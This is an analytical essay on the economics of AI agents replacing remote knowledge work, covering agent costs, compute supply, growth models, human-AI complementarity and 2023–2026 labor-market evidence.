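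The agents may also succeed mainly on cheaper projects, in which case multiplying p by the average price overstates the benefit. In 2025, the six projects that the agent Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or $287 each, less than half the overall average. With a 2.5% success rate and a $600 price, p × H comes to $15, but Manus completed only about $7 worth of work per project attempted. After paying $2.34 for each attempt, the client could have afforded less than six minutes of checking per project at $50 an hour.

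If Fable 5.2's successes were also worth $287 on average, trying it first would save $118 of human work per project and cost $170. Its successes would need to be worth at least $412 on average for the client to break even, or $266 if an attempt costs $60. There is some reason to think they are, because the 2025 pattern is based on a handful of successes, and by July agents were doing at least as well on long projects, which usually cost more, as on short ones.

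The $412 threshold also applies to single projects. The median project cost $200, so if every attempt cost $120, a client would lose money by giving the agent a typical job, and the average saving would come from a minority of large projects. In practice a small job should take fewer tokens, but the hour of checking may not shrink as much, and that hour alone costs a quarter of the median project's price.

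Clients can do better than these averages by choosing what to delegate. Suppose Fable 5.2 succeeds on 75% of one half of the projects and 7.5% of the other half, an average of about 41%. A client who can tell the two halves apart would give the agent only the first half and save an average of $140 per project across the whole set, instead of $78. This may be why companies can report large savings from AI in one department while tests across many kinds of work show small ones.

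Undetected errors, however, raise the agent's cost. If the checker misses 5% of the agent's failures, and each one costs the company $2,000 in refunds and repairs, that adds $59 to the average project, which cancels most of the $78. People make expensive mistakes too, so only the errors beyond those a person would make should count. But the agents submit more than half of their projects with unacceptable flaws, and an AI judge passed more than twice as much work as human evaluators did, so the check can't be left to another agent yet.

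Mazeika and colleagues use a more generous measure of savings, "autoflation". It gives the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the projects when the client uses the cheapest successful method for each:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost of person, cost of agent) / Σ cost of person

When an agent fails a project, autoflation treats the agent's cost as infinite, so the client pays a person to do the work and saves nothing. It leaves out the cost of the failed attempt and of checking the work, as if the client knew in advance which projects the agent could do. With $120 attempts and a 41.3% success rate, autoflation would be 33%, compared with 13% under the rule above. The "cost savings" measure on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page treats failures the same way. It also averages the percentage saved on each project, so a $100 project counts as much as a $10,000 one.

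### Cheaper models, bigger bills

The cost of a fixed level of AI ability is falling fast. Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured it on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, faster than the cost of electricity or computing ever fell. At that rate, an attempt that costs $120 now will cost about $9 in a year at the same quality.

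Office work may not be getting cheaper as quickly. The five benchmarks use tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI noted in an earlier review that prices had fallen at different rates across tasks. Checking a report or a floor plan also costs as much as before, because a person does it.

Employers mostly want better results, though, and those cost more per task. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk, explains that reasoning models become more accurate as users spend more on running them. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the most an agent could spend on one project rose from $30 in 2025 to $150 for Fable 5 in July 2026, even though Anthropic charged less than half as much per token for that model as for its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview.

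Spending more on an AI agent can be worthwhile if it makes success more likely. An extra $100 pays off on a $600 project if it raises the chance of success by more than 17 percentage points, but on a $200 project the increase must be more than 50 points. It can therefore make sense to use the best models at their highest settings for expensive projects. Agents won't be worth using on cheap projects until the abilities of the previous year's best models cost only a few dollars.

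For some employees, AI already costs a sizable fraction of their wage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. An engineer who earns $50 to $100 an hour costs $400 to $800 a day, so at the upper wage, $300 of tokens has to raise the engineer's output by 38% to cover its cost. The $300 is a limit for some staff, and the typical engineer surely uses less.

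### How many agents the world's chips could run

An agent's price also depends on how many agents the world can run at once. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough chips to run the equivalent of about 7 million workers on tasks AI could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The range is so wide mostly because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people.

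A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents could run at the same time. It projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, then estimated how many chips that would allow and how many agents they could serve. The estimate was 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models. On cheap models, the upper limit was nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8.

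An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, so 33 million agents would work as many hours as 139 million people with 40-hour weeks, and 171 million agents would match 718 million people. Both workforces would be far larger than the 16 to 53 million Americans who do remote knowledge work. The world has roughly a billion knowledge workers, according to caseymilkweed's *Compute as People*, so the chips could supply between 14% and 72% of the world's current hours of knowledge work. These comparisons assume that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's, but it could be worth far more or far less.

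They also assume that every chip runs agents, but companies also use chips to train models, answer searches and recommend videos. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and some of that went to training. Delays in building data centers could also leave chips idle. So there will probably be enough computing power by the end of 2027 to replace a large number of remote workers, if agents can do the work, but not to replace all of them worldwide with the best models.

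### Why scarcity could keep agents expensive

Agents need a lot of computing power because they work from long records. To write each new token, a chip must read the record from memory, so a longer record slows the chip down and leaves memory for fewer users. Epoch AI estimated in May that Nvidia's newest chips could together produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of agents.

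It also estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. If both rates continued, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* has since found faster growth in the capacity to run agents, but demand would still grow about twice as fast as supply.

When chips are scarce, an agent's price depends on what employers will pay, and its running cost only sets a minimum. Suppose an accountant costs $400 a day, and an agent that does the same work needs $20 of computing and $50 of checking. With plenty of chips, competition between AI companies would push the agent's price toward $20. If there were only enough chips to replace one accountant in ten, employers would bid the price up to nearly $350 a day. Most accountants would keep their jobs, the employers who got agents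 would save almost nothing, and the AI companies and chip owners would keep the difference between the agent's price and its computing cost.

As the supply of chips grew, the price would fall, and accountants competing with the agents would have to accept lower pay or find other work. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages converge in the long run to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what people do. Because of comparative advantage, that could still be a decent wage if chips had much more valuable uses.

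A shortage of computing power would also change which jobs AI replaces first. If replacing a programmer paid $800 a day takes as much computing power as replacing a support worker paid $160, the programmer's employer can outbid the support worker's. This protects the support worker only while the job needs a top model, because a small model uses far less computing power.

So far, prices show little sign of scarcity. Anthropic cut the price of cache reads in September and its other prices in November, although Epoch AI had predicted in May that a shortage would drive up the price of the most capable models. Companies can ration computing power without raising prices, and the limits that frustrated Fable 5.1's subscribers may be an example. But employers who pay by the token got a better model for less money, and as long as that continues, scarcity is a poor reason to expect agents to stay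 expensive.

### What automating remote work could be worth

If agents became cheap and plentiful enough to do all remote work, the economy could grow enormously. Epoch AI's Matthew Barnett estimated that US GDP would at least double, and thought growth of more than tenfold likelier. He used a standard formula for how two kinds of work combine to produce output:

Y = A × [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

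Y is output, R and N are the amounts of remote and non-remote work, and A is a scale factor. Barnett set the remote share α at 34%, his estimate of the share of tasks that people can do remotely. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. He assumed that AI would multiply remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the displaced workers would move to non-remote tasks.

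In the pessimistic case, σ is 0.5, and physical work becomes a bottleneck. A construction company with unlimited free architects still needs builders. If remote work (R) and physical work (N) both start at 1, even infinite remote work raises output by only 52% (1/0.66). Displaced workers who take up physical tasks increase N by about a quarter, raising output to 1.9 times its original level, which is Barnett's doubling. In the optimistic case, σ is 10, so additional remote work can replace most physical work and output keeps growing with the number of agents.

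Barnett prefers a high σ partly because of the pandemic, when about a third of American workers switched to remote work yet GDP fell by only about 9%. Much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. Fitting the formula to such data gave him a σ of 12.9, though he said to take the exact figure "with a huge grain of salt". A more basic problem with the inference is that an accountant working from home is still doing accounting. The economy survived the switch because the accountant's location mattered little, which doesn't show that more accounting could replace a nurse or a roofer.

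His other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for a bias in which results get published suggested about 4. This comparison is more relevant, but those studies covered ordinary changes in the workforce, which are far smaller than a hundredfold increase in one kind of work.

The supply of chips limits the optimistic case most. Barnett's assumption corresponds to tens of billions of digital workers. If all 171 million agents in Li and Bye's upper estimate for the best models worked for the US economy, they would supply about 13 times its current remote work. Using 13 instead of 100 in the formula lowers the optimistic result to about 5 times current output, but lowers the pessimistic result only from 1.9 to 1.8 times. Cheap models could supply more than 100 times the current remote work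 if they were good enough to do it. Barnett assumes the number of agents, whereas in *GATE* (2025), a later Epoch AI model, investment in computing determines how much work AI automates. *GATE* also includes the costs of adjusting to rapid investment.

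## Whether people stay worth employing beside AI

Even if agents were cheap and plentiful, an employer would keep anyone whose work added more than it cost. The third premise is that few such people would remain, because adding people to a team of agents would no longer improve the result enough to justify their pay. In late 2026 this is false for most whole jobs, since agents still fail at too much of the work. But it is already true of some tasks, and at least one company has removed people from a step because they could not keep up with AI.

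### One slow step in a fast process

Suppose AI makes a share s of a process n times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/n)

If AI does 90% of the work on an insurance claim 50 times faster, the whole claim goes through about 8.5 times faster. A ten-hour claim would take 71 minutes. Human work would take up 60 of those minutes, so even infinitely fast AI would save only 11 more.

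This result can support either side, depending on how well agents do the human part. A competitor whose agents also did that part 50 times faster would finish the claim in 12 minutes, and the firm that kept its staff would be at a serious disadvantage. But if agents need five hours of failed attempts to do what takes a person one hour, the AI-only firm takes more than four times as long as the firm that kept its staff. If agents can't do that part at all, the AI-only firm never settles the claim.

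The formula measures how long one claim takes, not how many claims a company can handle. A company with a slow human step can still process more claims by assigning more people to that step. The formula also leaves out waiting, which often takes longer than the work. A ten-minute approval may sit in a manager's inbox overnight while the agents do nothing. The company can shorten the wait without going all-AI, for example by letting agents settle small claims alone and sending only the large ones to a manager.

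### Why the last human tasks can gain value

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model of production, in which the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of all the tasks, so one bad step can ruin the result. Part of the inspiration was the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold (Conversable Economist, 2026). Many jobs work roughly like this model. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

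If a project's quality is the product of the quality of its ten tasks, and a person does each task at 0.9, the project's quality is 0.35. Improving one task to 0.99 adds only 0.035, because the gain is multiplied by the quality of the other nine. If AI raises those nine to 0.99, the same improvement to the remaining human task adds 0.082, more than twice as much. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's conclusion that automating some steps "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain."

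The same multiplication can also weaken the case for employing the person. If an agent could do the last task at 0.99 and the person can't get above 0.9, the person's shortfall loses the employer more output than it did when the other tasks were done less well. In the O-ring model, good people therefore become more valuable at tasks AI can't do, but the reward for building AI that can do those tasks also grows.

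Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over one task, a worker with limited hours can spend more time on the others and do them better. The result can therefore improve even if the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, each task's quality equals the hours spent on it, and the result is worth the product of the four qualities, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of 1, the worker has two hours and 40 minutes for each of the other three, and the result is worth about 19.

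Once machines do three of the tasks, the worker can spend all eight hours on the fourth and reach a quality of 8. Replacing the worker would then improve the result only if a machine did that task more than four times as well as the worker originally did. This would be a strong reason to keep people if quality kept rising that much with extra time, but it does so in few tasks. If quality stops improving after three hours, a machine only needs a quality above 3, and an employer might accept less to save a salary. The argument is much stronger for a lawyer preparing a difficult negotiation than for a clerk approving invoices.

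Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, common measures of AI exposure, which add up the tasks AI can do, overstate how many workers AI will displace. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar point in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that this depends partly on demand. If lawyers need only a tenth of the time per case and don't use the time saved to do better work, clients must bring ten times as many cases to keep them all busy. Gans also warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker.

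### How much weak links slow the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call the tasks that limit total output "weak links". If AI could do an unlimited amount of the work that now accounts for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They assume that work a remote worker could do at a computer makes up a third of GDP. The table shows what unlimited amounts of it would add.

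| σ | Increase in GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |
| 1 or more | Unlimited |

Jones assumed in a later article that cognitive work accounts for half of the economy's inputs and still got 19%, according to Conversable Economist. The formula gives that result if σ is about 0.2. The choice of σ therefore matters more than the amount of work AI can do. Barnett's optimistic case for growth depends on a σ far above 1.

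The two economists also simulated the pace of change. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its old rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches about 6% a year by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Even then, growth does not explode until shortly before 2060, and it never does if people must always do some essential tasks. To measure past automation, the economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". The numbers come from a preliminary draft and deserve less trust than the mechanism.

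Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts the mechanism but objects that weak-link tasks protect workers only while people do them. He expects robots to match typical workers at general physical labor by about 2030, after which growth would be limited mostly by things like energy. That date rests on the big assumption that progress in computer tasks will carry over to physical ones. But the objection is sound, since an electricity shortage doesn't create jobs for analysts.

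Slow economic growth is compatible with the complete replacement of remote workers. In the calculation that gives 19%, AI has already automated all of their work, and the weak links are nurses, roofers and others who work in person. For the weak-link argument to show that remote workers keep their jobs, the weak links have to be within remote work. Jones (2026) suggests one in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that computers can invert a matrix very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. The best models were still weak at that kind of judgement in Epoch AI's November tests, but the theory doesn't rule out AI learning it.

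When displaced office workers move into the remaining jobs, they ease these bottlenecks, as in Epoch AI's *GATE* model, but they also compete with the people already doing that work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers could still gain overall, but only if AI vastly outperforms the people it replaces. If an agent is only 5% cheaper than an accountant, the accountant loses a job and the clients save very little to spend on other people's work.

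### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage

People can be worth employing even if AI is better than they are at everything. Suppose a company can use a processor for a day either to do $2,000 worth of drug research or to answer 100 support tickets, and a person can answer 20 tickets a day. Hiring the person frees a fifth of the processor's day for research, which is worth $400. The company gains if it pays the person less than $400 a day, even though the processor answers tickets five times as fast. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in answering tickets, because the person gives up less valuable work to answer each one than the processor does.

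Now suppose a better model answers 1,000 tickets a day on the same processor. The person's 20 tickets free only $40 worth of processor time, or 2% of its day. The person still has a comparative advantage in answering tickets, but $40 is less than the US federal minimum wage for an eight-hour day.

The long-run wage in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) follows the same logic:

w = α × r

where α is the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work and r is what a unit of computing power could earn elsewhere. More efficient models lower α and push wages down, while new and valuable uses for chips raise r and push wages up. Either way, workers' share of total income falls toward zero as computing power grows. If workers still earned today's roughly $18 trillion in an American economy 60 times its current size, they would get about 1% of the income instead of 60%.

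Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because, as Fortune (2026) summarizes it, most work isn't important enough to replace. This is a reason to expect people to have jobs, but not much comfort to those who want their jobs to matter. The argument also seems to apply better to physical and personal services than to office work, because reproducing an hour of routine office work will likely come to need very little computing power.

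People can also have a comparative advantage and still not be worth hiring, because employees need instructions, make mistakes and take up a manager's time. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the analogy of people trading with ants. Ants could do some useful jobs, such as cleaning inside pipes, but people don't hire them because nobody can explain the job to them. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, asks when humans become horses. Horses could still pull carts after trucks arrived, but for most owners the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

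### What happened when programmers got AI

The theories disagree about how much the remaining human steps matter, and programming is the best place to look for evidence because AI has already sped up much of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). The company put no limit on their spending on AI tools.

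By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order. He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5 times. They couldn't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI, because that increase reached everyone at once. The gain was 44% in code collections started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% figure is statistically uncertain. The difference may arise because older code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, though the newer code's more modern technology could also explain it.

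The extra code then had to get through review. Because the company had also grown, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mainly by giving the work to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
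| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, because the company cut back on human review and the product didn't visibly get worse. But the reversal rate is a crude measure of quality. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that no employee has read becomes a problem only when somebody has to change it. The study also doesn't show that the company could have done without the people who still reviewed two-thirds of the changes.

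The strain on reviewers extends beyond this company. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, adopters saved 180% more batches of code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. The researchers attribute the gap to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as review, testing and deciding what to include.

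Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link model to the results for autocomplete, the earliest of the tools, which only helps people type code. The best fit has a σ of 0.25, meaning that more code is a poor substitute for more review. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did everything else at the old pace. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, apparently because they also help with later steps. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the process.

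Releasing an app doesn't mean anyone uses it. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings they received in their first three months stayed flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or customers may have no more time for apps than before. If customers' time is the limit, replacing the last programmer with AI won't increase how much people use apps, and an AI-only firm will face the same limit as other firms.

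The two studies also suggest different reasons why the gains grow. He and colleagues found that output rose as developers used AI more, with no clear extra gain for AI users after new models came out. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of one coding agent rose sharply after a better model arrived. Skilled users will be hard to replace if the gains come from experience with AI, but their own contribution could shrink if the gains come from better models. He and colleagues had few non-users left for comparison by the time the newest models came out, so their result is weak evidence that better models matter little.

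### Whether people plus AI beat AI alone

Both programming studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, but the third premise requires comparing AI with people to AI without them. The largest review of this, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

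The results depended on whether people or AI did better alone. In one experiment, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Combining people and AI also looked more promising for creating content than for making decisions, though little of the data concerned creative work.

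A person can catch most of an AI's mistakes and still make the result worse. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 decisions right, and a reviewer overrules it 15 times, correcting six of its ten errors but changing nine decisions that were right. The result has 13 errors instead of 10. The reviewer helps only if more than half of the changes are improvements, which gets harder as the agent's errors become rarer and subtler.

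Newer studies have found mixed results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. AI models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Many of those using the models left out important details or ignored a correct suggestion. This suggests that putting untrained people between an AI and a decision can make the results worse, but a company would normally use someone who knew the subject.

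The freelance marketplace Upwork did test that in 2025, on more than 300 simple, low-priced jobs from its own site. Expert feedback raised agents' completion rates by up to 70% compared with working alone. Upwork earns its money from human freelancers, so it had an interest in this result, but the result is also what we would expect from the bird experiment for work where people are still better.

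None of these experiments used the models of late 2026, and the more recent evidence is indirect. In both the freelance tests and Epoch AI's tests, AI still judged finished work less well than people did. As long as that is true, a competent person who checks an agent's work probably improves it.

The improvement also has to be worth the person's pay. If checking a task takes an hour and costs $50, and each undetected failure costs the company $2,000, a checker who catches every failure is worth hiring only if the agent fails on more than 2.5% of tasks. Fable 5.2 failed 58.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so for now a checker is worth hiring for such work. For a structural engineer's calculations, where a failure might cost $2 million, checking would be worthwhile even if the agent failed once in 30,000 attempts. People are therefore likely to keep their jobs longest where mistakes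 are expensive, provided they can still find the mistakes.

### What chess suggests

In chess, the human contribution eventually shrank to almost nothing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for years afterward a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at deciding which positions to analyze and which program to trust.

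Chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled the best of them was usually making a mistake. Correspondence chess still allows players to use computers, but most top-level games now end in draws, so even a player who can improve on the computer's moves has little chance to show it. It took well over a decade after a program first beat a champion for human help to become nearly worthless. An AI agent that outperforms an employee may therefore still benefit from the employee's help for some time, though AI is improving much faster now than chess programs did then.

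The comparison fails in some important ways. A chess program never has to find out what a client wants, because the goal is always checkmate. Both players can see the whole board, whereas an account manager may know from a phone call last year that a customer is about to leave. A program can also play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately, which few office jobs allow.

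People can still make a living from chess, but only because audiences like to watch people play. Some remote workers, such as coaches and therapists whose clients want to talk to a person, may be able to rely on a similar preference. Bookkeepers probably can't, because few customers care whether a person does the work.

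## What has happened to remote knowledge workers so far

AI has taken over some cheap freelance work and has probably kept some beginners from getting their first office job, but it has not caused mass unemployment. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0%, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

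An employer who starts using AI can dismiss people, stop hiring, or keep the staff and change what they do. Layoff figures capture only the dismissals. If a fifth of a company's support staff quit each year and the company replaces none of them, its support staff will shrink by 36% in two years without any layoffs. If people keep their jobs but do different work, the change may not show up in employment figures.

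### Dismissals

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so AI accounts for about 0.3% of these if the companies are right about the cause.

The reasons companies give for layoffs may not be accurate. A company with falling sales may blame AI because efficiency sounds better to investors than weak demand, while a company that fears bad publicity may leave AI out of its announcement. The true number of layoffs caused by AI could therefore be higher or lower than the announced number.

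Goldman thinks AI is weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the tech industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs blamed on AI. This helps explain how unemployment can stay low while some office workers lose their jobs, though few of those workers are likely to retrain for construction trades.

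### White-collar jobs that never appeared

The shortfall in hiring is much larger. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. The trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is 31.9 million. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes mostly from workers not being hired, rather than from layoffs.

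A general recession can't explain this, since other kinds of work grew. But the gap between the trend line and the actual figures doesn't show what caused it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Offshoring could also contribute, because a job that moves from Ohio to India disappears from the US figures even though a person still does it. AI can't easily explain the early part of the decline, because models were far weaker then.

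Job advertisements are slightly better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed across the broader economy. If 20% of postings were normally entry-level, that drop would leave 18.4% to 19.4%. The average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers may have been unusually willing to hire beginners.

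Even a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is compatible with low unemployment. It equals about 0.9% of the US labor force, so it would raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point even if everyone affected were looking for work. Many presumably found other jobs or stayed in education, and some may be freelancing. In Upwork's (2026) survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, the share who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in one year, but such a large jump is hard to believe.

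### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI does the simple tasks that companies used to give to beginners, employment should fall first among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

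The study compares jobs that are more and less exposed to AI at the same employer. This removes the effect of higher interest rates if they lead a company to cut all hiring equally, but not if it cuts programmers more than receptionists. Uneven cuts are plausible because programmers mostly build products that will earn money later. Offshoring is a less likely explanation, since the result held when the researchers excluded jobs that people can do remotely. That also means the result isn't specific to remote work.

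Timing is the main weakness. The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before many companies were using AI seriously. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and tech companies were cutting back after the pandemic.

Other researchers found little or no effect. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues found that the mix of US occupations was changing slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread, but that the change had started before ChatGPT was released. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either.

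*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, July 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found that employment fell while pay barely moved. The wage effect in the 2026 study was concentrated among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect on top earners, which is odd for a technology that mostly does office work.

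The employment results are easier to reconcile. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their numbers reduces the occupation's total employment by only about 1%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. The payroll finding may well be real, but even then it means that these careers have become harder to enter, while most people who already have jobs are keeping them.

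### Freelancers

Freelance marketplaces react faster than ordinary employers, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the next project. Effects appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* describes research on 92,547 Upwork freelancers, in which the number of writing jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2%. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* covers another study, of 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023. Postings for work that AI could easily automate fell by 21% compared with postings for manual-intensive work.

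Newer figures show much larger declines. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) collects them from Upwork and from Vollna, a company that tracks its listings:

| On Upwork | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing projects posted | 2025 | −32% |
| IT and networking projects posted | 2025 | −27% |
| Translation projects posted | 2025 | −20% |
| All projects posted | First half of 2026 | −19.1% |
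| Entry-level projects posted | First half of 2026 | −29.3% |
| Contracts for generative AI and creative work | First quarter of 2026 | +90% |
| Average revenue from such a contract | First quarter of 2026 | −13% |

Upwork's managers told investors that AI was especially hurting contracts of $500 or less. A client who once paid $50 for a product description can now get one from a chatbot in a minute. But AI may not be responsible for the whole fall in postings, because Upwork has also been pursuing larger clients and describes its approach to small businesses as "quality over quantity". Comparing entry-level projects with others is more informative, because a fall in overall demand should affect both. Entry-level projects fell by about 13% relative to all projects.

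Upwork (2026) reported in its remarks on the third quarter of 2026 that spending per contract had risen 9% to a record, and that spending on freelancers with AI skills had risen 55% to $112 million, about an eighth of the total. Average spending per contract can rise even when freelancers earn less overall. Suppose a client used to post five $100 projects and one $1,000 project. If AI takes the five small ones, the average rises from $250 to $1,000, but the client spends a third less.

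### Whether clients care more about price

If AI lets a mediocre translator produce nearly the same text as an excellent one, clients have less reason to pay for excellence. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this in 2.26 million contracts that 49,610 Upwork freelancers completed between January 2021 and March 2026. They used a difference-in-differences design:

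effect = (change in exposed work) − (change in unexposed work)

If contracts for translators fell by 10% after ChatGPT's release and those for music producers fell by 3%, this method would count the difference of seven percentage points as the effect of AI. That is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and they did move roughly in parallel before the release. Siddiq and Zhang found that demand for translation, the work most exposed to AI, fell by 7.0% relative to work with no exposure, and by 9.6% in the last year of the data.

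To see what clients paid attention to, the researchers predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win each quarter from four kinds of information: the freelancer's self-description, education and work history, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They ran the prediction with every combination of the four to calculate how much each contributed. In the work most exposed to AI, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8%, while that of hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

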